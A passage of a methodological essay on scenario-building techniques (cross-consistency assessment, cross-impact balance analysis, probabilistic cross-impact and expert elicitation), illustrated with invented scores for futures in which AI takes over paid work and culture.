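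Only four of the 24 configurations survive. In three of them, people do most of the work, keep a strong hold over government and make most of the culture, with a different policy in each. In the fourth, people have lost their hold on work, government and culture, and the government does nothing about it. The result is a story everyone on the panel already knew, in which people either keep control of society or lose all of it at once. The excluded configurations include those in which AI does the work and voters share out the profits, and those in which people keep their jobs but lose control of the government.

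None of the five reasons shows that a pair is impossible. The third has counterexamples, since several Gulf monarchies share oil revenue with citizens who cannot vote them out. A panel is more likely to notice this if it has to write down its reasons. It can test each reason by asking for the best counterexample before entering the X.

Johansen recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which the team changes individual judgements and sees how the results change. In the stricter version of the example, lifting the exclusion between human work and AI-made culture raises the number of survivors from four to seven, while lifting any other single exclusion adds only one or two. The team should therefore discuss that pair again first. The reason for excluding it is weak, because music and film could pass to AI while employers still spend most of their labour budget on nurses and builders.

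A team can also give the blank matrix to a second panel that hasn't seen the first panel's marks. If the second panel leaves open a pair that the first excluded, the team should normally restore it, because the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to exclude a future. This works best if the panels have different backgrounds, since two groups of AI researchers could easily have the same blind spots about parliaments.

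### Grading instead of deleting

Yes-or-no marks don't rank the configurations that remain. One in which every pair fits well counts the same as one in which every pair is barely possible. Marking doubtful pairs with a K helps, because the pairs stay in the box and the team can see which configurations contain several of them. If the stricter panel had used a K for each of its five extra exclusions, all 20 configurations would have remained, and the four familiar ones would have differed from the rest only in having no Ks.

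Johansen mentions an alternative method with a finer scale of five consistency levels. Ritchey warns against grading more finely than the panel's knowledge allows, and finds three levels enough for most problems. If a panel can't say why a pair deserves a 4 rather than a 3, choosing between them adds noise.

Averaging the grades instead of excluding pairs, as researchers did in one study of AI futures, can also rank an impossible configuration above a possible one. Every configuration in the running example contains six pairs. Suppose 5 means a perfect fit and 1 means impossible. A configuration with five perfect pairs and one impossible pair averages 26/6, or about 4.3, so it ranks above one whose six pairs all get a 4. A team that averages grades therefore still has to exclude the impossible pairs separately.

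### Contradictions among three states

Even if every pair is judged correctly, the check can miss contradictions among three or more drivers. Suppose a government can afford any two of a large army, free university and low taxes, but not all three. If each is a yes-or-no driver, all 12 pairs of states are possible, so the check keeps all eight configurations, including the impossible one that combines all three policies.

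The running example has a weaker case. AI doing most of the paid work, voters having a strong hold, and a policy of "neither" are compatible in pairs. All three together are strange, because voters who have lost their wages and can overrule the AI companies would presumably vote themselves an income. Two of the 20 survivors, one for each state of culture, contain this combination.

Judging every set of three states would be laborious, because a box with ten drivers of three states each has 3,240 such triples, compared with 405 pairs. It is quicker to check the pairs first and then review each remaining configuration as a whole, as Russell Rhyne did in Field Anomaly Relaxation. According to Duczynski, Rhyne expected the pair check to remove about 999 of every 1,000 configurations and the second review to remove about half of the rest. The second review is practical only if few configurations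 remain, and it gives the panel another opportunity to delete whatever seems odd.

### Arranging the survivors into sequences

A cross-consistency assessment produces an unordered list of configurations, some of which may be unreachable from the present. Field Anomaly Relaxation addresses this by ending with a tree whose branches start from the present.

Duczynski's study for Australian special forces is a full-scale example of the procedure. His group collected more than 60 candidate drivers and merged them into seven, including political will, regional stability and technology. The box had 14,400 configurations and 334 pairs of states. After the pair check, 403 configurations remained, about 3% of the total and thirty times the share Rhyne expected. The group then departed from Rhyne's method by merging similar configurations into 46 clusters. They put each cluster on a sticky note and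 moved the notes around a wall, asking which situation could plausibly turn into which, until nobody had further changes to suggest. The group developed eight named worlds and 20 written scenarios from the resulting tree, which had no dates.

A configuration that is implausible as a lasting state may be plausible as a stage in a sequence. In the running example, voters who have a strong hold but no wages and no income from the state are unlikely to accept this for twenty years. They might well be in that position for the year between losing their jobs and the next election. That year could shape much of what follows, because the voters may use their hold to tax AI profits or lose it before they get the chance. A panel that had deleted the configuration as implausible would have removed the point where these two futures diverge.

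The links in the tree depend on the group's judgement as much as the exclusions do, and there are no formal rules for drawing them. One of Duczynski's links goes from a fairly stable world to one with an environmental catastrophe and a weaker Australian economy, and he suggests continued forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia as a possible cause. The second world also has a cohesive Australian society, but his table of pairs marks domestic cohesion and environmental catastrophe as incompatible, so the pair check should have removed that world. Either the table or the cluster contains a mistake, and readers can't tell which because Duczynski published the marks without the reasons for them.

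## Finding self-supporting futures with cross-impact balances

The pair check in the running example let through two odd configurations, in which voters have lost their wages and could vote themselves an income but don't. Cross-impact balance analysis accounts for the pressure such voters would put on policy. A panel scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other drivers. A configuration passes if no driver has an alternative state with a higher combined score than its current one.

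### Scores, sums and the test

The scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no influence, though Weimer-Jehle allows larger numbers for exceptionally strong ones. They cover direct influences only. If AI weakens unions and weak unions lose elections, a panel that includes unions as a driver scores those two links and leaves out AI's indirect influence on elections.

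The scores fill the cross-impact matrix. Each row belongs to a state that exerts influence, and each column to a state that receives it. To test a configuration, an analyst marks the rows of its states and adds up the marked scores in every column. The total is the impact score of that column's state:

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Here zᵢ is the state of driver i in the configuration, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for its influence on state l of driver j. The configuration is consistent if the chosen state of every driver scores at least as high as each of its rivals:

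θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every driver j and every state l of that driver

A driver's lead is the chosen state's score minus the best rival's score. The configuration's consistency value is the smallest lead of any driver. If the value is positive, every chosen state outscores its rivals. If it is zero, at least one driver's chosen state only ties with its best rival. If it is negative, the configuration fails because at least one chosen state scores below a rival.

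Enumeration then consists of repeating the test for every configuration in the box. It needs nothing harder than addition and comparison.

### An opinion network of five people

Weimer-Jehle demonstrates the procedure with an example of five people who each agree with a public proposal, disagree with it or are indifferent. Each person is a driver with three states, so there are 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Some of the people influence others. Each set of three numbers in the table gives the scores for the influenced person's agreement, indifference and disagreement, in that order.

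| Influence | Speaker agrees | Speaker is indifferent | Speaker disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tom on Max | (1, 0, −1) | none | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Nancy on Max | (2, 0, −2) | none | (−2, 0, 2) |
| Ray on Helen | (2, 0, −2) | none | (−2, 0, 2) |
| Helen on Tom | (3, 0, −3) | none | (−3, 0, 3) |
| Helen on Nancy | (2, 0, −2) | none | none |
| Helen on Ray | (2, 0, −2) | none | (−2, 0, 2) |
| Max on Tom | (2, 0, −2) | none | (−2, 0, 2) |
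| Max on Nancy | (1, 0, −1) | none | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Max on Ray | (−3, 0, 3) | (−1, 2, −1) | (3, 0, −3) |

Ray, as the last row shows, tends to take the opposite view to Max.

Weimer-Jehle first tests the configuration in which Tom is indifferent, Nancy and Max disagree, and Ray and Helen agree. Tom receives (3, 0, −3) from Helen and (−2, 0, 2) from Max, which add up to (1, 0, −1). His indifference scores 0 and agreement would score 1, so his lead is −1. Nancy's scores are also (1, 0, −1), but she disagrees, so her lead is −2. The other three have leads of 5, 2 and 2. The consistency value is therefore −2, so the configuration fails.

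A computer would test the other 242 in the same way, but taking Max's three possible opinions in turn gives the answer by hand.

Suppose Max agrees. Ray then disagrees whatever Helen thinks, because Max's influence on him (3) outweighs hers (2). Helen follows Ray and disagrees. Tom also disagrees, because Helen's influence on him (3) outweighs Max's (2). Nancy agrees with Max, since Helen's disagreement doesn't affect her. Nancy pulls Max towards agreement with a strength of 2 and Tom pulls him towards disagreement with a strength of 1, so Max agrees, as assumed. This configuration is consistent, with a value of 1.

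If Max disagrees, Ray agrees and Helen follows him. Her agreement outweighs Max's disagreement for both Tom and Nancy. But then Tom and Nancy both push Max towards agreement, which contradicts the assumption, so no configuration in which Max disagrees can pass.

If Max is indifferent, the influences on him have to cancel. Tom's influence of 1 and Nancy's of 2 can't cancel each other, so both must be indifferent, and Tom can only stay indifferent if Helen is. Ray is then indifferent because Max is. All five are indifferent, with a value of 0.

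These are the two consistent configurations that Weimer-Jehle reports. In both, Tom and Ray have the same opinion although neither directly influences the other. The correlation comes entirely from the people between them, without anyone entering it in the matrix.

The second configuration also shows that "self-supporting" is slightly too strong a term. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, an introduction to the method from a Canadian research centre that studies interacting global crises, describes the result as combinations of mutually supportive states. That fits the first configuration well, but in the second, four of the five people have scores of (0, 0, 0), so they stay indifferent only because nothing pushes them to change.

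### Why rows sum to zero

Each set of three scores in the table sums to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because a driver can be in only one state at a time, so anything that makes one state more likely makes the others less likely. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025), which covers a model of the world with 11 drivers and 45 states, applies the same rule. If a team is confident that one state will promote another, it must offset that positive score with an equal total of negative scores for the alternatives to the promoted state.

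The calculation works without the rule, because adding the same number to every score in a row changes nothing. (A row here means the influences of one state on all the states of one other driver.) If each row i that acts on driver j goes up by a constant aᵢ, the new impact scores are

θ′ⱼ(l) = θⱼ(l) + Σᵢ aᵢ

The extra term is the same for every state l, so it shifts all the competing scores equally. The differences between them don't change, and the same configurations pass the consistency test. The rows (3, −3), (6, 0) and (0, −6) are therefore interchangeable, and (2, 2, 2) has the same effect as (0, 0, 0).

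Only the differences within a row matter, so two panel members who agree about an influence can accidentally give it different weights. For example, both may judge an influence on a driver with two states to be strong. One writes (3, −3), while the other scores only the state that benefits and writes (3, 0). The first difference is six and the second is three, so the second member's entry counts half as much. A zero-sum rule, which requires the scores in each row to add up to zero, prevents this.

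Matrices can also be equivalent in a less obvious way. If an analyst adds a number to every score in one column from one driver and subtracts it from every score in the same column from another driver, all the totals stay the same. Two panels may therefore attribute an effect to different causes and still get the same futures, so it's worth comparing their results before arguing about individual scores.

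A score of zero is harder to interpret because the Cascade Institute's team entered it when a state had little or no influence, when its promoting and hindering effects roughly cancelled, or when the team was too uncertain to judge. The calculation treats all three cases as no influence.

### A matrix for work, government, culture and policy

The next table contains a full set of invented scores for the running example. "Sharing" is short for "AI profits taxed and shared out". The dashes mark a driver's influence on itself, which the standard method leaves out.

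| Influence of | on paid work (people, AI) | on citizens' hold (strong, weak) | on culture (people, AI) | on policy (limits, sharing, neither) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do most paid work | – | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | (1, −2, 1) |
| AI does most paid work | – | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1, 1) |
| Citizens' hold is strong | 0 | – | 0 | (1, 1, −2) |
| Citizens' hold is weak | 0 | – | 0 | (−1, −1, 2) |
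| People make most of the culture | 0 | (1, −1) | – | 0 |
| AI makes most of the culture | 0 | (−1, 1) | – | 0 |
| Limits | (3, −3) | 0 | (1, −1) | – |
| Sharing | (−1, 1) | (3, −3) | 0 | – |
| Neither | (−2, 2) | 0 | (−1, 1) | – |

Critics could dispute the rationale for each row. Limits reserve whole occupations for people, which is why the score is 3. Without limits or sharing, competition pushes firms to replace their staff, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Sharing favours AI slightly, since people with a secure income resist automation less. Wages and income from taxed AI profits both give citizens leverage over their government. Culture has a smaller effect.

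Voters with a strong hold want one protection or the other, so the policies of limits and sharing each get a 1 and "neither" gets −2. People who have jobs favour limits and see little reason for sharing. Once AI does most of the work, there are few jobs left for limits to protect. Sharing then gains supporters, but so does doing nothing, because the companies that profit from the change have more money for lobbying.

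A good first test is the configuration closest to most rich democracies today, in which people do most of the work, hold the government to account and make the culture, and policy is "neither". Only policy acts on paid work, and "neither" gives people −2 and AI 2, a lead of −4. On policy, the rows for working people and a strong hold add up to (2, −1, −1), so limits beat "neither" by 3. The configuration fails on two drivers, with a consistency value of −4. On these scores, today's arrangement won't last once AI labour is cheap unless policy changes.

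### Futures A, B and C

Three of the 24 configurations pass. Each cell in the table shows the chosen state, its impact score, the score of the highest-scoring alternative and the difference between the two scores.

| Driver | Future A | Future B | Future C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid work | People: 3 against −3, lead 6 | AI: 1 against −1, lead 2 | AI: 2 against −2, lead 4 |
| Citizens' hold | Strong: 3 against −3, lead 6 | Strong: 0 against 0, lead 0 | Weak: 3 against −3, lead 6 |
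| Culture | People: 2 against −2, lead 4 | AI: 1 against −1, lead 2 | AI: 2 against −2, lead 4 |
| Policy | Limits: 2 against −1, lead 3 | Sharing: 2 against −1, lead 3 | Neither: 3 against 0, lead 3 |
| Consistency value | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In Future A, limits keep people in work. Their jobs give them a strong hold over government, and because they have jobs to lose, they vote to keep the limits. A similar loop in the opposite direction sustains Future C, which Kulveit and colleagues fear most. People have no wages and little say, so they can't obtain either protection, and without protection, both work and culture stay with AI.

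Future B is roughly what Tom Davidson expects, with AI doing the work and voters living on a share of the profits. It passes only because of a tie. Losing paid work subtracts 2 points from the score for a strong citizen hold and losing culture subtracts 1, while the shared income adds 3, so both states of the hold score 0. If the panel had scored the shared income at 2 instead of 3, Future B would have failed. Davidson and Kulveit could agree on most of the matrix and still disagree about that entry, and in this matrix the future with an automated economy and citizens in charge depends on it.

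A tie allows either state, but the future with a weak hold is not self-supporting, because a weak hold changes the policy scores. With a weak hold and AI doing the work, those scores are (−3, 0, 3), and sharing scores lower than "neither".

### Why the other 17 fail

Of the 20 configurations that passed the pair check, eight have people doing most of the work under sharing or "neither". Both policies favour AI doing most of it instead, so all eight fail on paid work.

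In the remaining 12, work and policy fit together. Six of these fail because culture doesn't match work, as these scores require. For instance, if AI does the work, AI also gets the higher score for culture under both sharing and "neither".

That leaves A, B, C and three others:

- People do the work and make the culture under limits, but their hold is weak. The hold fails, because working people who also make the culture favour a strong one by 3 to −3.
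- AI does the work and makes the culture, and the profits go to everyone, but citizens' hold is weak. Work, culture and the hold all pass, the last by a tie. Policy fails, because "neither" scores 3 and sharing 0. A government that voters can't remove has little reason to keep paying them.
- AI does the work and makes the culture under "neither", but citizens' hold is strong. This is one of the two odd survivors of the pair check. It fails twice, since the hold should be weak (3 against −3) and the policy should be sharing (2 against −1). Correcting the hold leads to Future C and correcting the policy leads to Future B, so the order in which the two change would matter a great deal.

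The other odd survivor, in which people make the culture, is one of the six that fail on culture. It also fails on the hold and on policy.

The four configurations that the pair check removed, in which AI does most of the work under limits, also fail here, so the check didn't change the final list. That won't always be true, because a score of −3 only makes a state less attractive, and strong support from elsewhere can outweigh it. An impossible pair therefore still needs an explicit ban.

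Three of the 24 futures survive, one fewer than when the overcautious panel excluded every unlikely pair. Futures A and C survived both methods, but the panel had deleted Future B on the ground that people without wages have little leverage. The matrix records that judgement as a score of −2, which an income from another source can outweigh.

### Software

For larger boxes, analysts need a computer. Weimer-Jehle's free program ScenarioWizard tests every combination, and he reports in his 2023 textbook that published studies use it almost exclusively. *PyCIB*, a newer Python package by ag-ross, runs the same test, lists all consistent configurations if the box is small enough, and can repeat the analysis with random changes to the scores.

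*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a preprint by Ross and Ross (2026), uses PyCIB to study Germany's energy transition, with a language model simulating the expert panel. Its 15 drivers have three states each, giving 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 configurations. Ross and Ross consider enumeration feasible only for small boxes and run 10,000 random simulations instead. An ordinary laptop could still enumerate this box, since testing one configuration takes 45 sums of 14 scores and the whole box needs about nine billion additions. Their better reason for simulating was that they wanted sequences of configurations over time, which a list of consistent configurations doesn't provide.

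### When influences don't simply add

The method assumes that each influence has the same strength regardless of the other drivers. In the running example, sharing adds 3 to the score for a strong hold in every configuration. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since people who live on a state payment may lose bargaining power if the state turns against them.

Suppose the payment strengthens citizens' hold by 3 points if courts stop the government from withdrawing it, and weakens the hold by 1 point if the government can cut off its critics. Suppose also that the courts make no difference without the payment. Adding a fifth driver for the courts can't reproduce this pattern. Moving from weak courts to strong ones would have to add 4 points with the payment and 0 without it, but a fixed score adds the same amount in both cases.

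The simplest repair is to split the state. "Sharing that courts protect" and "sharing at the government's discretion" can each have their own row of scores, which enlarges the box from 24 configurations to 32. Weimer-Jehle's textbook describes another repair, filling in a separate matrix for each state of the driver that alters the influence. Ross and Ross add a rule to the calculation that raises the score from fast permits to a strong electricity grid by 1 when public acceptance is high and permits come quickly. Such rules are easy to add, but each is another judgement that somebody has to justify.

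Some joint effects can be captured by adding up separate scores, with no repair needed. Weimer-Jehle builds a matrix for the logical operation "and", in which a driver Z should take the state 1 only if drivers X and Y are both at 1. X and Y each give Z a pair of scores, the first for state 0 and the second for state 1. A driver gives (2, −2) when it is at 0 and (−1, 1) when it is at 1. If both are at 1, the scores add up to (−2, 2) and Z goes to 1. If only one is, they add up to (1, −1) and Z goes to 0. This is somewhat fragile, because a third driver that gives (−2, 2) would send Z to 1 with only one of the two conditions met.

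He also builds a matrix for "not". Since "and" and "not" together can express any logical function, he concludes that cross-impact balances are equivalent to a universal computer. A logic circuit is a closer comparison, because a universal computer has unlimited memory and a matrix has a finite number of configurations. This means that for any finite set of configurations, some matrix has exactly that set as its consistent ones. Simple addition therefore doesn't limit what the method can represent in principle, although the matrix may need extra drivers and states that have no obvious meaning to a panel.

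The proof does not show whether a particular panel has found the right matrix. If a suitable matrix exists for every list of futures, a list the software produces is only as credible as the scores entered into it.

### Consistency, probability and plot

Futures A and C both have a consistency value of 3. The value measures how far the scores could shift before they favored another state for some driver. It doesn't imply that A and C are equally likely, or that either is more likely than Future B. The value also depends on the scale of the scores. If the panel doubled every score that acts on policy, the same three configurations would still pass, but the values of A and C would rise from 3 to 4.

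Failing the cross-impact balance test does not make a future impossible. The two odd configurations could be passing stages. Something outside the morphological box, such as a war, could also push a country into a configuration that fails the test, and the country could take a long time to leave it.

Ross and Ross add that a consistent configuration can still make a poor story, because the drivers and scores may contain assumptions that clash when someone writes them out. Their German example has this problem. In the sequence they select, climate policy becomes stricter in 2045, and public acceptance falls between 2045 and 2050. The two changes are unrelated in the model, since each came from a separate random draw, but most readers would assume that the strict policy annoyed people. A writer who gave that explanation would be adding a cause that the analysis doesn't contain.

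Future B raises a similar question, because citizens' influence over government and the income they receive sustain each other. This arrangement is stable once it exists, but the scenario's author still has to explain how voters got the tax passed while their jobs were disappearing.

### Cross-impact analysis with probabilities

Earlier cross-impact methods aimed to estimate probabilities. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) trace them to Future, a game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card named an uncertain event and its probability. Players rolled a die to find out whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed. Many later methods in effect played this game thousands of times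 on a computer and counted the results. Rare combinations of events seldom appear in such counts, even if they would be disastrous.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, argue for returning to probabilities and criticise cross-impact balances as too restrictive. They cite an example of Weimer-Jehle's in which only three of 324 configurations are self-supporting, and they construct matrices in which none are.

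An empty list can be the correct result. Suppose a government regulates AI once its use is widespread and repeals the rules once it isn't, while AI spreads only when there are no rules. None of the four combinations of regulation and use is consistent, because each one leads to the next. If the judgements are right, the country would keep cycling through them.

Their objection about risk is harder to answer. Someone assessing a nuclear waste repository must not underestimate the danger, and an analysis of three configurations leaves out whatever could go wrong in the other 321. The same applies to AI. In the running example, the configuration in which citizens live on a payment from a government they can't remove fails the test, but anyone estimating the risk of losing control would want to include it.

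Salo and colleagues replace the scores from −3 to +3 with a ratio of probabilities:

C = P(a given b) / P(a) = P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))

The expert judges how many times more likely state a becomes if state b is known to occur. A ratio of 1 means the two are independent. Unlike a score of 2, the ratio has a definite meaning, and researchers can compare experts' past ratios with what happened. The ratio also stays the same if a and b are swapped, so the running example needs only 30 ratios, one for each pair of states, instead of the 60 entries in the cross-impact matrix.

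Experts also have to supply the probability of every state, which is difficult because they must work out much of what the analysis was supposed to determine. For example, to estimate how likely AI is to do most of the paid work in 2045, an expert must average over all the policies that governments might adopt by then, weighting each by its probability.

The answers must then obey the laws of probability. Suppose an expert gives people a 40% chance of doing most of the work and a strong hold a 50% chance, and thinks that people doing the work would multiply the chance of a strong hold by 1.5. The probability of both is then 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The remaining 0.2 of the strong hold's 0.5 must come from cases where AI does the work, so the ratio for that pair must be 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.67. If the expert gives a ratio of 0.5 instead, which sounds just as reasonable, the chance of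 a strong hold comes to 45%, contradicting the original 50%. Roponen and Salo show the same problem in the energy system of an invented island, where plausible-looking ratios give joint probabilities that sum to 1.014 instead of 1.

Salo and colleagues deal with this during the interviews. Before each question, software works out which answers would be compatible with the earlier ones. The experts can give ranges, and the program finds the highest and lowest overall risk that fits all of them, provided someone has also estimated the harm in each configuration. The computation becomes difficult when there are many drivers. Roponen and Salo accept contradictory answers and look for the probabilities that fit them best, adding one driver at a time. They used this method to study how 3D printing could affect the Finnish Defence Forces. The method can handle larger problems, but drivers added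 early probably affect the result more than later ones.

Even a complete and coherent set of answers does not fully determine the probabilities of the configurations. In the running example, the state probabilities and the 30 ratios contain only 14 independent numbers, while the 24 configurations have 23 independent probabilities. Many distributions therefore fit the same answers, and the software has to select one. Roponen and Salo's calculation starts from an even spread and usually ends close to it. This is a sensible default, but it means the precise-looking percentages depend partly on that choice as well as on the experts' answers.

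The ratios also lose the direction of influence. In the running example, sharing adds 3 to a strong hold, while a strong hold adds only 1 to sharing. A single ratio would show that the two tend to occur together, which is enough to estimate how likely Future B is. But a government that wants to know whether introducing the payment would protect its citizens' power needs the first score, which the ratio doesn't contain.

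## Collecting the influence judgements and testing their weight

Future B survives only because some invented scores happen to tie. In a real study, people have to supply the scores, and a panel may need to agree on nearly two thousand. The team then has to find out which scores the results depend on.

### Asking about direct influences

The standard question covers one pair of states at a time. *Using cause-effect graphs to elicit expert knowledge for cross-impact balance analysis* (Stankov, Useche and colleagues, 2021) reproduces it from Weimer-Jehle's 2006 paper. In the running example, it would be roughly: "Suppose the only thing you know about the country is that AI does most of the paid work. Considering only the direct influence of work on citizens' hold over government, do you take this as a hint that the hold is weak, or as a hint that it isn't?" The expert answers with a score for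 the direction and strength of the influence.

The wording is clumsy because it is meant to keep experts from imagining the rest of the country while they answer. Experts who do so include the effects of drivers that have their own rows in the matrix. For example, someone who pictures a bleak 2045 may score everything in it as bad for citizens.

Experts can also misread the word "hint". If a country shares out its AI profits, that is a hint that its voters are powerful, since weak voters would probably not have got the money. But in this case voters are influencing policy. An expert who scores it as policy influencing voters records one effect in both directions, which makes Future B look more self-supporting than it is.

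Indirect influences can cause a similar error. In the running example, AI doing the work weakens citizens' hold by 2 points. It also moves culture towards AI, which weakens the hold by another point. An expert who includes both effects when judging work will enter −3 instead of −2, and the row for culture then subtracts its point again. Counting culture twice brings the support for a strong hold in Future B to −3 − 1 + 3 = −1, so the future fails.

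Whether an influence is direct depends on which drivers are in the box. The running example has no driver for trade unions, so any harm that joblessness does to citizens by weakening unions belongs in the score for work's influence on citizens' hold. If the team adds unions later, the panel has to remove that effect from the score.

Stankov and colleagues designed a questionnaire to make this easier in their study of food, transport and health in Latin American cities. It covered 11 drivers, such as car use and the price of healthy food, each of which could be low or high. An interviewer first asked whether one driver directly influences another and entered zeros if the expert said no. Otherwise the expert picked from a set of small graphs the one that best showed how the second driver responds to the first. The interviewer then explained the chosen graph in words, so that experts could change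 their minds if it wasn't what they had meant. Each graph corresponds to a fixed set of scores.

One graph covers both states of the influencing driver, which would otherwise need separate ratings. The graphs also make lopsided influences easier to notice. An expert who has just said that high car use strongly promotes inactivity may assume that low car use strongly hinders it, although people who give up their cars may take the bus instead.

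Stankov and colleagues piloted the questionnaire on three researchers, translated it into Spanish and Portuguese, and tried it on three more people. They present it as a simpler alternative but report no comparison with the standard question, so the graphs may produce better scores or only make them quicker to collect. The graphs also require drivers that run from low to high, so they can't be used for policy in the running example, where limits, sharing and "neither" have no natural order.

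### The workload

A panel judges each pair of states in both directions, so a cross-impact matrix needs twice as many judgements as a cross-consistency assessment of the same morphological box. With 15 drivers, there are 15 × 14 = 210 possible influences of one driver on another. If every driver has three states, each influence needs 3 × 3 = 9 scores, for a total of 1,890. At one minute per score, the panel would need 31.5 hours, or about four working days, without any discussion.

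*Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) gives 10 to 20 drivers with two to four states each as the typical size of a study. A study at the low end of this range needs 360 scores, and one at the high end needs 6,080. The paper reviews what researchers wrote about the method in 13 reports, and one of their main complaints is the time it takes. The time required also limits the number of drivers, so teams leave out factors that matter somewhat less but are far from negligible.

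Some of the scoring can be avoided. Weimer-Jehle estimates that about half of the influences matter. If so, asking first whether each one matters, yes or no, leaves 945 scores to collect. If every row also has to sum to zero, the third score in each row follows from the other two, which leaves 630.

A team could also divide the matrix among specialists. Five people would each give 378 of the 1,890 scores, but only one person would judge each influence, so the team would not find out if a colleague would have given the opposite sign.

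### Where the scores come from, and what to do with dissent

Scores can come from published research, interviews or workshops. Research is the easiest to check because readers can look it up, but an analyst still has to translate the findings into scores. For example, the analyst must decide whether a paper on unemployment and voter turnout supports a −1 or a −2 for the influence of joblessness on citizens' hold. Experts interviewed separately can't copy one another and don't have to contradict a senior colleague in public. In workshops, they can discover that they meant different things or learn from specialists in other fields.

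Workshops also tend to end in a consensus, but Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite a warning by Musch and von Streit that the agreed score is sometimes just a majority vote or the opinion of the most powerful person in the room. They also quote the researcher Eric Kemp-Benedict, who noted that the worldviews of the people filling in the table influence the results. This is true of most work on the future, but he thought the formal appearance of cross-impact balances made it easier to overlook.

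The choice of panel matters for the same reason. In the 16 energy studies that Weimer-Jehle and colleagues compared, teams usually invited stakeholders when they wanted values or local knowledge in the scenarios, and experts when they wanted to explore what could happen. One of the researchers, Wachsmuth, cautioned that stakeholders push their own interests and seldom question their assumptions. With AI the two groups overlap, because the people who know most about the technology often work for the companies that a policy of limits or taxes would affect.

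It is hard to find out how much experts disagree. The review describes disagreement but gives no figures for it. Most reports that describe how researchers collected the scores mention no trouble with the experts, but experts can find a method easy to use and still give opposite answers.

The running example shows why the disagreement should stay on record. AI doing the paid work scores (−1, 1) on culture, meaning that it hinders human-made culture and promotes AI-made culture. A dissenting panellist might expect people without jobs to write more songs and make more films, and so give (1, −1). The average is (0, 0). The table shows which futures pass with each pair of scores, with their consistency values in brackets.

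| Scores of AI work on culture (people, AI) | Futures that pass |
| --- | --- |
| (−1, 1), the original | A (3), B (0), C (3) |
| (1, −1), the dissenter | A (3), B with human-made culture (2), C (0), C with human-made culture (0) |
| (0, 0), the average | A (3), B (0), B with human-made culture (0), C (2) |

The averaged matrix produces a list of futures that neither side believes in. It also hides the most interesting result, that the dissenter's judgements allow a country to automate its economy and keep its citizens in charge without relying on a tie in the scores.

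A better procedure is to have everyone write down a score and a reason before the discussion, settle the differences that come from misunderstandings, and analyse the remaining ones using separate matrices. Wachsmuth, for example, analysed dissenting worldviews separately. This procedure takes more work, but a team can save effort by first checking whether a disagreement changes the list of futures.

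### Influences without a precedent

An expert on Germany's energy supply can draw on decades of experience with wind farms and fuel prices, but nobody has seen a country in which AI does most of the paid work. The score of 3 from sharing to a strong hold therefore rests on analogies. Someone who thinks of the Gulf monarchies and their oil money will give a low or negative score, while someone who thinks of Norway, where oil money pays for public services and voters regularly change the government, will give a higher one. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, so it shows at most that such money doesn't have to weaken voters.

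Without cases to go on, experts are likely to rely on whatever account of the future they find most convincing. The matrix then contains the story that enumeration was supposed to replace. In the running example, for instance, the score for firms replacing staff when there are no limits or sharing follows the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, and one of the three consistent futures is the one they fear most. The calculation shows only that the parts of their argument fit together on these scores, which also allow Futures A and B, so it isn't independent evidence for the argument.

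One remedy is to build a matrix for each school of thought. Neither Kulveit nor Davidson has published one, but the panel can guess from their arguments where the two matrices would differ. A matrix for Kulveit and colleagues might lower sharing's support for a strong hold from 3 to 2, which removes Future B. Davidson expects people with money to constrain culture through what they buy. If this means AI-made culture doesn't weaken citizens, the panel can delete culture's influence on citizens' hold. A strong hold then scores −2 + 3 = 1 against −1, and the consistency value of Future B rises from 0 to 2.

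Futures A and C pass with a value of 3 in both versions, but this isn't strong evidence for them because the two matrices share nearly all their other scores. The comparison does show that, to settle whether Future B could last, the two sides would have to find out how much political power people keep when the state provides their income and machines make their culture.

Experts can also attach a confidence code to each score to distinguish a guess about 2045 from a well-documented effect. This helps only if they know when they are guessing. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters judged a diplomatic break more likely after imagining an invasion that would cause it. Similarly, a convincing story about AI could raise both an expert's score and their confidence in it.

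Publishing the reason for each score is probably the most useful safeguard. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues recommend it because readers can then judge whether the score is sound. For AI, a reason should name the mechanism and the closest historical case. Readers can also see when twenty scores rely on the same essay and so aren't twenty separate judgements.

### Five experts played by one language model

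Ross and Ross's preprint on Germany's energy transition avoids most of the workload by having a language model supply the scores. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview plays five experts, who cover policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and the European and global context. In a simulated workshop, the experts choose the 15 drivers and their states, then score every influence. The prompts instruct them to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly, but they must finish with a single score and a short reason for each item. They work in batches because the whole matrix is too long for the model to handle at once.

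The simulated experts also give each score a confidence code from 1 to 5. A program then varies the scores at random in 10,000 simulated runs, with larger variations for lower confidence. The standard deviation, or typical size of the variation, is 0.2 points for a code of 5 and 1.5 points for a code of 1. Ross and Ross add random shocks over time and use further simulated panels to select a sequence of events and turn it into numbers.

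They kept transcripts of all the simulated discussions, more than 250,000 words in total. A critic could look up the reasoning behind any score, which is rarely possible with a human workshop. Reading everything would take about 17 hours at 250 words a minute. But even if every word concerned the matrix, there would be only about 130 words per score.

Ross and Ross argue that their approach takes days instead of months and costs almost nothing to repeat, so poorer countries could afford such studies. A team can rerun the workshop with different experts, and people can step in to correct it at any point. Ross and Ross describe the work as a proof of concept and report no comparison with a human panel, so their study doesn't show whether German energy experts would have given similar scores.

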